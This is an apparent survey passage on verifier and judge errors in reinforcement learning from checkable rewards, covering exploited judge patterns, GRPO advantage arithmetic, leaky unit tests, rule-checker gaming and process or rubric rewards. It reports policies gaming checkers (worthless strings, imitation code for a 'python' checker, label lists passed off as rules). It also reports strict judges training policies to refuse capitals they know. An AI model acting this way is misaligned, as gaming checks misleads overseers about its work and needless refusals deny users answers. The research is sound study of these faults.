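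No run without planted patterns led to exploitation within 300 steps. This is reassuring for these patterns and this policy, but not for judges in general. Huang and colleagues' larger policy found a worthless string without any planting, and Wang's policies fooled reference-free judges with fluent wrong solutions, which are not among the 14 patterns.

Exposure can be calculated only for patterns that someone thinks to test, and training records may not reveal the others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a scorer that accepts every correct output and also some wrong ones. They prove that its prompts, outputs and scores look exactly as they would if every accepted output were correct. No monitor can therefore detect the errors from these records alone, and someone has to check the correctness of some accepted outputs independently. (The proof assumes that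 the monitor knows nothing about correctness beyond the scores. A person who sees an isolated symbol accepted as a solution does know more.)

Moya and colleagues also derive the conditions under which wrong outputs become a larger share of the accepted ones. Wrong accepted outputs contribute to the update in proportion to their current share, so growth in that share tends to reinforce itself. Training on correct outputs makes them likelier than rejected ones. This adds to the growth if the same changes also favor wrong accepted outputs over correct ones, and opposes it if they favor the correct ones.

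### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained some policies on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and others on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. All 12 runs in which the policy exploited a pattern used the hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs had the same judge, starting policy and seed and differed only in the problems. In seven of these pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. In the other five, it didn't exploit a pattern on either set.

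GRPO's normalization helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight outputs, each accepted output has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is the earlier formula for binary rewards, except that the variance is computed by dividing by seven instead of eight. When a worthless string is the only accepted output, $q$ is 1/8 and the string's advantage is $\sqrt{6.125}$, or 2.47. When the judge also accepts five other outputs, $q$ is 6/8 and the advantage is 0.54. The same mistake by the judge therefore has about 4.6 times as much effect on a problem that the policy otherwise fails.

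In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19–23% of outputs on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones. By the formula, an accepted output would have an advantage of 1.7–2.0 on hard problems and 0.7–0.8 on easy ones.

Rejections also matter, because a pattern that the judge accepts only sometimes has a negative advantage the rest of the time. Its average advantage is proportional to

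$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 60% of the time. If it accepts 20% of all outputs, the expression equals +1.0 and training strongly favors the pattern. If it accepts 65%, the expression equals −0.10, because honest attempts pass more often than the pattern does. This explains why some patterns on easy problems were not exploited despite exposures as high as 9.4. Multiplying the expression by the pattern's starting frequency gave a score that separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did.

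Without the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, an accepted output would still have about twice the advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Difficulty may not be the only cause, because the hard and easy problems came from two collections in different proportions. But the difference in advantages was similar within the larger collection.

A graded reward can also help most on hard problems, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Lyu and colleagues used binary verdicts, so a worthless string had to be judged correct. With a graded reward, it would only have to score slightly higher than the genuine but failed attempts in its group.

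### What comes with the rewarded pattern

Some rewarded patterns leave most of the policy's ability intact, while others destroy it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, using checkers with deliberately inserted faults. One checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to begin with that word but mostly still did the calculation properly. Another accepted any output containing "python", and the policy learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

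A checker with a lower overall error rate could do more damage. When the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, accuracy rose but leveled off too low. By about step 50, nearly every output earned a reward, which left little to learn from. But when the checker accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, accuracy could collapse, even though fewer wrong answers were accepted. Presumably the policy learned to aim for that side.

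False negatives did less harm. One checker rejected correct answers that used a common way of marking up formulas. The policy stopped using that markup and eventually reached about the same accuracy as with a correct checker, because the same answers could be written another way. If a judge rejects correct answers because of the question's subject, rewording won't help, and the policy can avoid rejection only by not answering.

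### A judge that doubts a whole kind of question

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this problem in 814 training runs. Their two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered short factual questions from memory. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so with an accurate grader, answering has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the answer is more likely right than wrong. Each run trained a policy on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

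Most of the judges were reference-free models of about the same size as the policies. A judge gave the probability that an answer was correct, and the answer was accepted if that probability was above a threshold the researchers chose. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold for a 9-billion-parameter judge used to train the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last three columns give the trained policy's results on new questions. Its score is the training reward recalculated with the true answers and multiplied by 100.

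| Judge's threshold | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Policy's wrong answers per 100 | Policy's score | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 49% | 18 | 81.7 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 26% | 18% | 6 | 81.0 | 42% |
| 0.94 | 42% | 6% | 2 | 74.3 | 88% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 2% | 0.4 | 69.0 | 98% |

For comparison, the policy trained with the answer key gave 11 wrong answers per 100, scored 83.7 and refused 2% of the questions about capitals of former states. The untrained policy scored 80.7.

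At the lowest threshold, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain. It said "I don't know" to about 1% of new questions and got 18% wrong. When a judge rewarded individual wrong answers, the policy learned them for the training questions, but this did not affect its answers to other questions. Yue and Vance showed this with a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions but only 35–36% of those to new questions, as expected by chance.

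A rewarded form of answer did carry over to new questions. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer ones in all eight runs. The worthless strings that Lyu and colleagues tested are a more extreme case, because the same string can earn a reward on many questions.

Raising the threshold reduced the number of wrong answers but also made the judge reject many right ones. About 83% of the policy's original answers were right, so any grader that accepts only 37% of them must reject at least 55% of the right ones (1 − 0.37/0.83). The rejected right answers are those the judge scores below the threshold. For example, it gave a probability of 0.96 to Rome being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected that answer at a threshold of 0.98.

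The training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. The policy answered 12 of these correctly, but at the strictest threshold the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals that it could name before training, but only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals. It could still produce most of the refused answers, giving the right capital for 94% of the refused questions when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

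The policy also refused 95% of the former-state capitals that this judge would have accepted even at the strict threshold.

### Changing twelve verdicts

To establish the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge during training with a fixed list of its rejections at the 0.80 threshold, and changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers. The trained policy refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted (0%, 1% and 13% in the three runs), and 90% when all 12 were rejected (79%, 93% and 100%).

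A repeat of the test used a stricter list from another judge. The policy refused 31% of the capitals when the list rejected none of the 12 answers, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all 12. The list's general strictness therefore caused some of the refusals, but four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to cause most of the rest. The smaller policy needed more rejections to show a similar effect. It refused 15% of the capitals with none rejected, 41% with four and 81% with eight.

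The usual measures don't show this loss. Across the question sets, policies trained with strict judges withheld an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions. The figure was 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with a grader that rejected correct answers at random. The strict judges had mainly changed which answers the policies withheld. To notice this, a developer would have to count refusals separately for each kind of question.

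The effect extended beyond former states. On new questions asking which country a place was in, the larger policy declined to answer 83% of those it had previously answered confidently and correctly. The figure was 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

A majority vote of five judges did not help either. The vote distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge, but at a strict threshold it rejected 11 of the 12 answers for one policy and 10 for the other. The policies then refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, respectively. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of three others usually rejected it too. At a looser threshold, the majority would have rejected only two and four of the 12 answers, but no policy was trained at that threshold.

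Exact checkers can cause a similar loss. On another set of questions, the checker rejected 37–39% of correct answers because they didn't match the answer key's wording. The rejections affected all kinds of question, and the policies learned to abstain in general. In four of six runs, the 7-billion-parameter policy ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

Another way to encourage abstention is to leave the judge lenient and increase the reward for "I don't know". GRPO's normalization would largely cancel the increase, so Yue and Vance stopped dividing by the standard deviation and raised the reward to 0.85. With the 9-billion-parameter judge, the special loss of former-state capitals disappeared. But the 7-billion-parameter policy abstained on only 17% of questions, versus 38% under the answer key, and gave twice as many wrong answers.

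### Replacing the judge with the policy's own vote

Yue and Vance recommend an alternative grader that uses neither a judge nor an answer key. Before training, the policy answers each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agree, only that answer earns a reward of 1. If fewer agree, only "I don't know" earns any reward. Agreement measures the policy's confidence in a particular answer, so this grader doesn't add doubts from outside the policy about a whole kind of question.

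Across two policies and three sets of questions, training with the self-vote scored on average 0.2 points below training with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The two policies refused to name 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

The self-vote could match the answer key because training with the key taught the policies little about new questions. An untrained policy that answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least scored 0.8 points higher on average than the policy trained with the answer key, when both abstained equally often. Training mostly taught the policies to recognize their own uncertainty without 32 attempts.

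The method failed in one of the six combinations, where it scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key. The 7-billion-parameter policy was overconfident on that set of questions, and answers on which 20 to 25 of its samples agreed were right only 47% of the time. Two runs that required 27 matching answers did about as well as training with the key. Choosing a suitable cutoff therefore requires some questions with known answers.

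Where a better judge was available, it was still more useful than the self-vote. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points above the self-vote without seeing the reference answers, and the 9-billion-parameter judge scored 3.1 points above it when given them. Neither judge caused the policies to refuse the former-state capitals at its ordinary threshold.

These results concern short factual answers and policies that a penalty kept close to their starting point. The researchers also looked for the same problem in open-ended requests, but the judges' wrongful rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers had no blind spot to test and did not train a policy on those requests.

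### Accidental errors in unit tests

In most of these experiments, the researchers planted the patterns or set the errors by hand. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether existing errors in a widely used set of programming tests do similar harm, and committed to the main analyses before collecting the data. The problems came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A later project had added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

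Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds for each of two rewards. One reward required a program to pass the original tests, and the other required it to pass the added tests. The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On new problems, all graded with the added tests, the policies trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than the others. The 95% upper limit on this difference was 0.75 points, below the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance.

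The policy did not learn to exploit the weak tests more often. The share of rewarded programs that failed the added tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The share also did not grow over 800 steps for two other policies, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, although the experiment with the smaller one could easily have missed a modest increase.

It is surprising that these mistakes didn't spread, because some updates rewarded only faulty programs. In about 12–14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the added tests. Zhang found that the untrained models already produced the same characteristic wrong results, and concludes that the weak tests selected for existing mistakes without introducing new ones. The mistakes probably didn't spread because a bug that passes the tests for one exercise usually earns nothing on another.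 In this way, such a bug is like the single wrong answers that Yue and Vance's policies memorized, and unlike a string that the judge accepts on most problems.

The real error rate was also below 15.3%. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the first policy that had failed the added tests and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others had failed because of faults in the added tests, such as inputs that the exercise did not allow.

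Training raised accuracy on new MBPP problems by only 2.3–2.9 points with either reward, so there was little improvement for bad rewards to undo. Longer training or a stronger policy might give a different result. On the problems most affected by weak tests, the first policy did 1.6 points worse when trained on the original tests, but the second appeared to do better.

Weak tests of this kind are easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained policy and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This closely predicted on which problems training would reward faulty programs (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of the errors.

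## Right answers reached by unsound reasoning

Zhang's faulty programs gave wrong results on some inputs, so better tests could expose them. But checking only the final answer can't reveal faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a policy might write that 17 × 20 is 330 and 17 × 4 is 78, then add them to get 408. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel. An exact checker accepts the answer, and so does any learned judge, however capable, that compares only the last step with a reference, as Su and colleagues' judge did. The update then makes the two wrong products more likely too.

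### Valid, sufficient and needed

Correct working for this problem would be 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408. Each step is valid, and together the steps are sufficient, because a reader could get 408 from them without knowing the question. If the policy could not have produced 408 without writing them, its answer also depends on them.

Reasoning can have some of these properties without the others. The version with 330 and 78 is sufficient, and the policy may well have needed it, but it is invalid. "Split the second number into tens and units, multiply each part by the first number and add" contains no mistake, but nobody could get 408 from it alone. A policy that has memorized the product might write out complete and correct working that had no effect on its answer.

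A person checking a model's answer needs written reasoning that is valid and sufficient to support it. Someone who wants to know how the model reached the answer also needs the answer to depend on that reasoning.

### What an exact check does to the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured dependence and sufficiency before and after training on an exact check. To measure dependence, they cut the reasoning off after its first $k$ tokens, made the policy answer at once and recorded the probability $p_k$ of its original answer. For reasoning with $T$ tokens, the score, which they call the causal importance of reasoning, is

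$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A policy that would have answered 408 from the start scores about zero, while one that becomes confident only at the last line scores much higher.

To measure sufficiency, they deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times. The test is lenient because the two answers only have to match and could both be wrong. Neither measure covers validity, so the working with 330 and 78 could score well on both.

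Yu and colleagues trained their main policy, a 3-billion-parameter model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle whose answers a program can check. Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 kinds and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The researchers then trained other copies of the policy to answer without reasoning. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies did about 5 points better on average than the ones that reasoned. On puzzles where either score ended high, the copies that reasoned did 18 points better. On the low-scoring puzzles, then, the policy was learning to answer without using the text it wrote first, and the exact check could not penalize this.

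Training the policy to imitate a few good explanations before reinforcement learning greatly improved its reasoning. For eight low-scoring puzzles, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. Using 64 explanations per puzzle raised the dependence score after reinforcement learning from 0.05 to about 0.4, and the share of reasoning that was sufficient from less than 10% to about 65%. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%. On a puzzle that required a series of changes to a grid of numbers, the policy wrote out the grid after each operation, whereas without the explanations it had drifted towards describing the operations in general terms. Reasoning that started out useful also tended to stay useful in the original 40 runs, so an outcome reward seems better at preserving good reasoning than at creating it.

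Adding a score for either dependence or sufficiency to the reward raised that score, and generally the other one too, without reducing accuracy. The gain in the unrewarded score is reassuring because it did not increase the policy's reward. A policy rewarded for sufficiency could raise its score by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also measured sufficiency after deleting any paraphrase of the question, and a gain remained. But rewarding either property still rewards false steps if the policy uses them and a reader can follow them to an answer.

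### Passing the checker without finding the rule

In some tasks, the answer itself is supposed to contain the reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied the logic benchmark described earlier, in which some models listed labels when asked for a rule. In a simple case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The statement "train0 goes east" also labels both examples correctly, so the checker accepts it.

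To tell the two apart, the researchers renamed the trains and cars but kept the colors, then checked the same output again. The rule about red cars still works, but a statement about train0 fails because train0 no longer exists. The test also catches lists written as rules, as when GPT-5 once wrote that a train goes east if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the examples.

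Two copies of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, were then trained for about 500 steps, each with a different checker. With the checker that used only the original labels, the reward and the score on renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed problems leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. With the checker that used the renamed problems, no gap appeared. Each checker was used in only one run, but the gap was large and grew steadily.

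The evidence from finished models is harder to interpret. On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 nano took the shortcut 368 times and the full GPT-5 only 4 times. GPT-5 mini took it 83 times at its highest reasoning effort and never at its lowest. Helff and colleagues blame training on checkable rewards, because older GPT models never took the shortcut. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo-3 models with this kind of training never took it either. A later Olmo version that was trained for longer took it 13 times.

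A better exact checker was enough to fix the fault, so no learned judge was needed. This worked because the task could be rewritten without changing what counts as a good rule. Most mathematics problems don't allow this, since their answers are single numbers or expressions that don't show how they were reached.

### A judge that never receives the reasoning

A judge that sees only the final answer can give a model even less incentive to reason than an exact checker does. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased experiment at the Indian company Gnani.AI. The model being trained had about 32 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active for each token. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a 26-billion-parameter judge compared neighboring responses without seeing the reasoning.

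Nothing in the judge's score constrained the reasoning, so its length drifted. When the developers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, the average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved. The judge may still have been right about those responses, because a polite, well-organized reply to an open-ended request may not need much working. But the same policy also had to solve mathematics problems. When the developers instead rewarded reasoning near a target length, the reasoning became 60% shorter and the policy lost more than 25 points on a mathematics competition. They settled on a penalty that applied only above a generous length limit.

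The developers also tried scoring 30% of the prompts with exact checks on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Of those groups, 35–49% tied and so contributed no updates. The judge had to rank the responses it compared, so none of its groups tied, and the checker's share of the updates fell from 30% to about 20%. Sampling replacements for the tied groups made each step 2.27 times slower, and the developers stopped after 30 steps. The policy nearly always solved or nearly always missed about 40% of the checker's problems. The choice of problems was therefore at least partly to blame, and the experiment is weak evidence on whether the two rewards can work together. An exact check wouldn't have assessed the reasoning, but it would have penalized the policy for dropping reasoning that it needed.

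### Shortcuts on science problems

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The solutions came from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted it as a shortcut if, at the step the problem was meant to test, the model replaced a derivation with something like a numerical search, a formula from memory or a guess checked against only some of the conditions.

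A panel of leading models flagged shortcuts in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to a separate set of easy problems. Among answers that an ordinary check would mark correct, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

Not all of these shortcuts are unsound reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. The model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tested the odd numbers around there and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product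 proves that the answer is right. The solution is valid, and a reward that penalized it would enforce a preferred method.

The panel also makes mistakes. Twenty-one experts with PhDs labeled 300 of the solutions, with one expert per solution. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Its percentages are therefore lower bounds only where shortcuts are common, although Ren and colleagues conclude that all of them are. When fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, the false alarms outnumber the misses. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the figure for Humanity's Last Exam from 37% to about 46%, but lower the figure for competition problems from 28% to about 26%. The correction is rough because the panel's error rates evidently vary with difficulty, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to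 the easy problems.

Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. As the instructions became stricter, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. So the models mostly had no proper derivation to replace the shortcut.

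The audit can't show that outcome rewards caused any of this, since it compares finished models whose training differed in many ways. If anything, newer versions took fewer shortcuts. The shortcut rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three versions of GPT and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three versions of Gemini. For Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2% in the newest version tested.

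### Rewarding the reasoning itself

A reward for the reasoning is usually called a process reward, and a reward for the final answer is called an outcome reward. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two by training reward models on the same solutions with different labels. Labels for each step produced the best reward models. Among labels for whole solutions, those from a large model trained to check steps worked better than those from checking the final answer. The main weakness of checking only the final answer is that it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. The experiment did not compare policies trained on the reward models' scores.

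*VeriGate* (2026) notes that models that score steps, like other learned judges, are open to reward hacking. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that bonuses for good-looking steps in a wrong answer can teach the policy to write fluent but incorrect reasoning. Its method subtracts the average bonus among a group's wrong answers, so the bonuses can rank these answers against each other without raising their average reward.

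### A rubric for each problem

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, replaced the check of the final answer with a judge that grades the whole solution. They began by having annotators read correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on an outcome reward, and sorted the unsound ones into six types:

| Type | Example |
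|---|---|
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the pattern true for every n |
| An error that doesn't matter | Getting x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of x |
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero |
| An unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case needed |
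| A numerical coincidence | Simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both sixes |
| A miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead there |

Miracle steps seem to come partly from answers that the policy can already produce without working through the problem. When Mang and colleagues made it answer directly, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely ones for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution. Memorization during earlier training is a likely cause, though they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

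Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote a rubric for each training problem. The rubrics target the six types, for example by requiring an explicit link between one step and the next, and are meant to allow any valid method. Gemini then scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to predict those scores. The judge's score was the reward for training a policy model, also with 4 billion parameters.

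Compared with the policy trained on final answers, the new policy wrote 71% fewer solutions with miracle steps (50 instead of 175). Ignored conditions fell from 232 cases to 113 and unproved assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more places to make mistakes.

The policy also solved more problems. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 57.9% to 83.9% when only the answer was checked. The share rose from 26.7% to 62.6% when Gemini also had to approve the reasoning. This stricter measure is still lenient for both policies, because one mistaken approval in 1,024 attempts is enough to count a problem as solved.

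Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the judge, and graded the final test, so a policy that had learned to produce solutions Gemini rates highly would do well on every measure except the ordinary answer check. Mang and colleagues made this worry much less serious by comparing Gemini's grading with that of human experts. They found close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect) and no bias towards the rubric-trained policy. The small judge was less reliable, with an F1 score of 0.69 at spotting unsound solutions. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound.

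So more of the new policy's solutions were probably valid, but it is unknown whether its answers depended on them. A policy can recall an answer and still avoid an obvious miracle step by learning to write a plausible derivation of that answer. Yu and colleagues' truncation test could detect this, as could repeating the direct-answer test on the new policy. The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from reading the reasoning and how much from using a graded score, since the outcome reward was binary. Training on a pass/fail version of the rubric score would separate these effects.

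### Scoring one step at a time

A single score for a solution still rewards or punishes all of its steps together. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this rewards wrong steps or punishes correct ones in about 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. According to a language model that checked each step, half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step. Across all solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

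In one method, a 20-billion-parameter judge applies a rubric to the solution and assigns each item to a numbered step. Some items, such as a clear derivation, add credit, and others, such as an arithmetic error, subtract it. The method then normalizes each step's credit across the solutions in the group that have a judged step with the same number. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the final answer, but only for the tokens in that step.

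In a group of eight with two correct answers, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If a step in one of the wrong solutions scores one standard deviation above the same-numbered step in the others, its tokens get −0.58 + 1 = +0.42, so the update reinforces a good step inside a failed attempt. The comparison only makes sense if same-numbered steps are comparable, but step 2 may set up an equation in one solution and solve it in another.

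With an 8-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when the rubric gave one score for the whole solution and 67.3% with a strong outcome-only method. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 75.8%, 73.1% and 72.3%. These tests compare final answers with known ones, so a judge's bias toward tidy reasoning cannot explain the gains.

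The evidence for sounder reasoning is much weaker. Xie and colleagues report that the share of solutions with a correct answer and no wrong steps, as graded by a language model, rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) with whole-solution rubrics to 46.7% (14 of 30) with step scores. A little under half of the increase came from getting more answers right (14 instead of 12). The rest came from two solutions under whole-solution rubrics that reached the correct answer but contained a wrong step. None of the correct solutions with step scores contained a wrong step, but neither did any of the untrained policy's four correct solutions.

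Xie and colleagues also measured the effect of rewarding the appearance of care. With whole-solution rubrics that gave credit for visible self-correction, the policy's solutions averaged 25 self-correction phrases, up from about one before training, and 48.1% of solutions repeatedly rewrote or rechecked the same steps. Step scores reduced these figures to about 15 phrases and 26.5% of solutions. The researchers argue that their method removes the incentive to game the rubric, but it still adds step credit to the advantage, so a step that the judge wrongly scores highly is still reinforced.

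### Matching a reference solution

A process reward can come from a program instead of a learned judge. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, whose reference solutions list each calculation. A program compared the policy's steps with these calculations, and the reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for overly long solutions. The policy reached 63.73% accuracy on the test problems with this reward and 53.75% with a binary reward for the final answer.

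The process reward had two advantages unrelated to sound reasoning. It could take fractional values, so it could separate outputs that a binary reward would score the same. This experiment used groups of five, and when the policy solves a problem one time in five, all five outputs get the same binary reward about a third of the time. The process reward also drew on the reference solutions, which contain far more information than the answers alone.

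The reasoning itself seems to have become worse. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the process-trained policy's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% after outcome training and 56% before any training. This is the opposite of the claim in the paper's abstract. GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the process-trained policy's solutions. Those solutions also had many more unnecessary steps. A policy can match the right intermediate numbers without connecting them properly.

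A reward that was 90% process and 10% outcome looks like a better compromise, with well-formed solutions 60% of the time and 61.10% accuracy, but each mixture had just one run. A mixture with 10% process scored only 49.30%, below the outcome reward alone. In the sample of 45 problems, the share of steps that matched the reference was lower after process training than after outcome training (64% against 77%), even though the process reward measured exactly that. The sample is too small to show whether process training damaged the reasoning, but it doesn't support the claim that the training improved it.

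### Checking proofs by program

For logic problems, a program can check the reasoning as strictly as it checks an answer. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions that give a set of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model writes an argument for each possible answer in turn. For "true" and "false", it can also submit a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. Each argument gets its own reward, which depends on its verdict, whether Lean accepts its proof and whether it agrees with the final answer.

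Persuasive wording can't get an invalid proof past Lean, but Lean checks only the proof. As Chen and colleagues explain, an accepted proof doesn't show that the premises were translated faithfully into Lean, and nothing verifies each step of the accompanying argument in English. The English reasoning could therefore be unsound even when the Lean proof is valid. A failed proof also doesn't show that a statement is unprovable, so "unknown" gets no proof reward.

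The checked proofs also contributed less to accuracy than the full system's results suggest. These are the averages for an 8-billion-parameter policy on 1,700 questions:

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Questions in English only | 80.70% |
| Questions translated into Lean as well, no training | 90.00% |
| Translation, training on random rewards | 91.94% |
| Translation, training on the final answer and format | 92.70% |
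| Translation, training with rewards for each line of argument | 93.67% |
| The same, with up to three attempts to repair a failed proof | 96.53% |

Translation alone accounts for more than half of the total improvement. Training on random rewards did nearly as well as training on correct answers, so little of the gain from ordinary training came from the rewards being correct. Rewarding each line of argument added about one point, and letting the policy repair its proofs with Lean's error messages added nearly three more. The test leaves out any question that failed translation, and any true or false statement without an accepted proof, so it doesn't measure performance on problems that are hard to formalize.

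Answers were graded against known labels rather than by a model, but accuracy doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. In a separate analysis, Lean accepted 42.3% of the proofs before repairs and 76.4% after, far below the system's accuracy, so many correct answers had no accepted proof.

### Ways to detect unsound reasoning

The tests in these studies look for different faults, and their costs differ widely.

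| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert audit | Invalid steps, gaps and guesses | Reasoning that the answer didn't depend on | Specialists who can follow each solution |
| Model audit | The same faults, on many more solutions | 39% of expert-confirmed shortcuts in Ren and colleagues' audit | One or more model calls per solution |
| Deriving the answer from the reasoning alone | Vague or missing steps | False steps that still lead to an answer | Two model calls per solution |
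| Cutting the reasoning short | Reasoning that the answer doesn't need | False steps that the answer does need | Repeated forced answers, and access to the policy's probabilities |
| Altering the problem | Outputs tied to details that shouldn't matter | Poor reasoning that produces a general answer | Another run of the checker, if the task allows a rewrite |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step in the proof | Bad translations, and errors outside the proof | Translation, then often several attempts at a proof |

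The faulty solutions to 17 × 24 show why one test isn't enough. A careful audit would catch the false products 330 and 78, but the derivation test would miss them because another model could easily add them to get 408. The derivation test would catch the vague plan that never mentions a number. Perfect working attached to a memorized answer would pass both tests, and only cutting the working short would show that the policy can give the answer without it.

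A capable model may not need to write anything down to multiply two small numbers, so a low dependence score isn't always a fault. A low score matters more on problems the model can't solve without written working, because there it suggests that the answer came from memory or a guess. A high score doesn't show that the model used the working the way a reader would assume.

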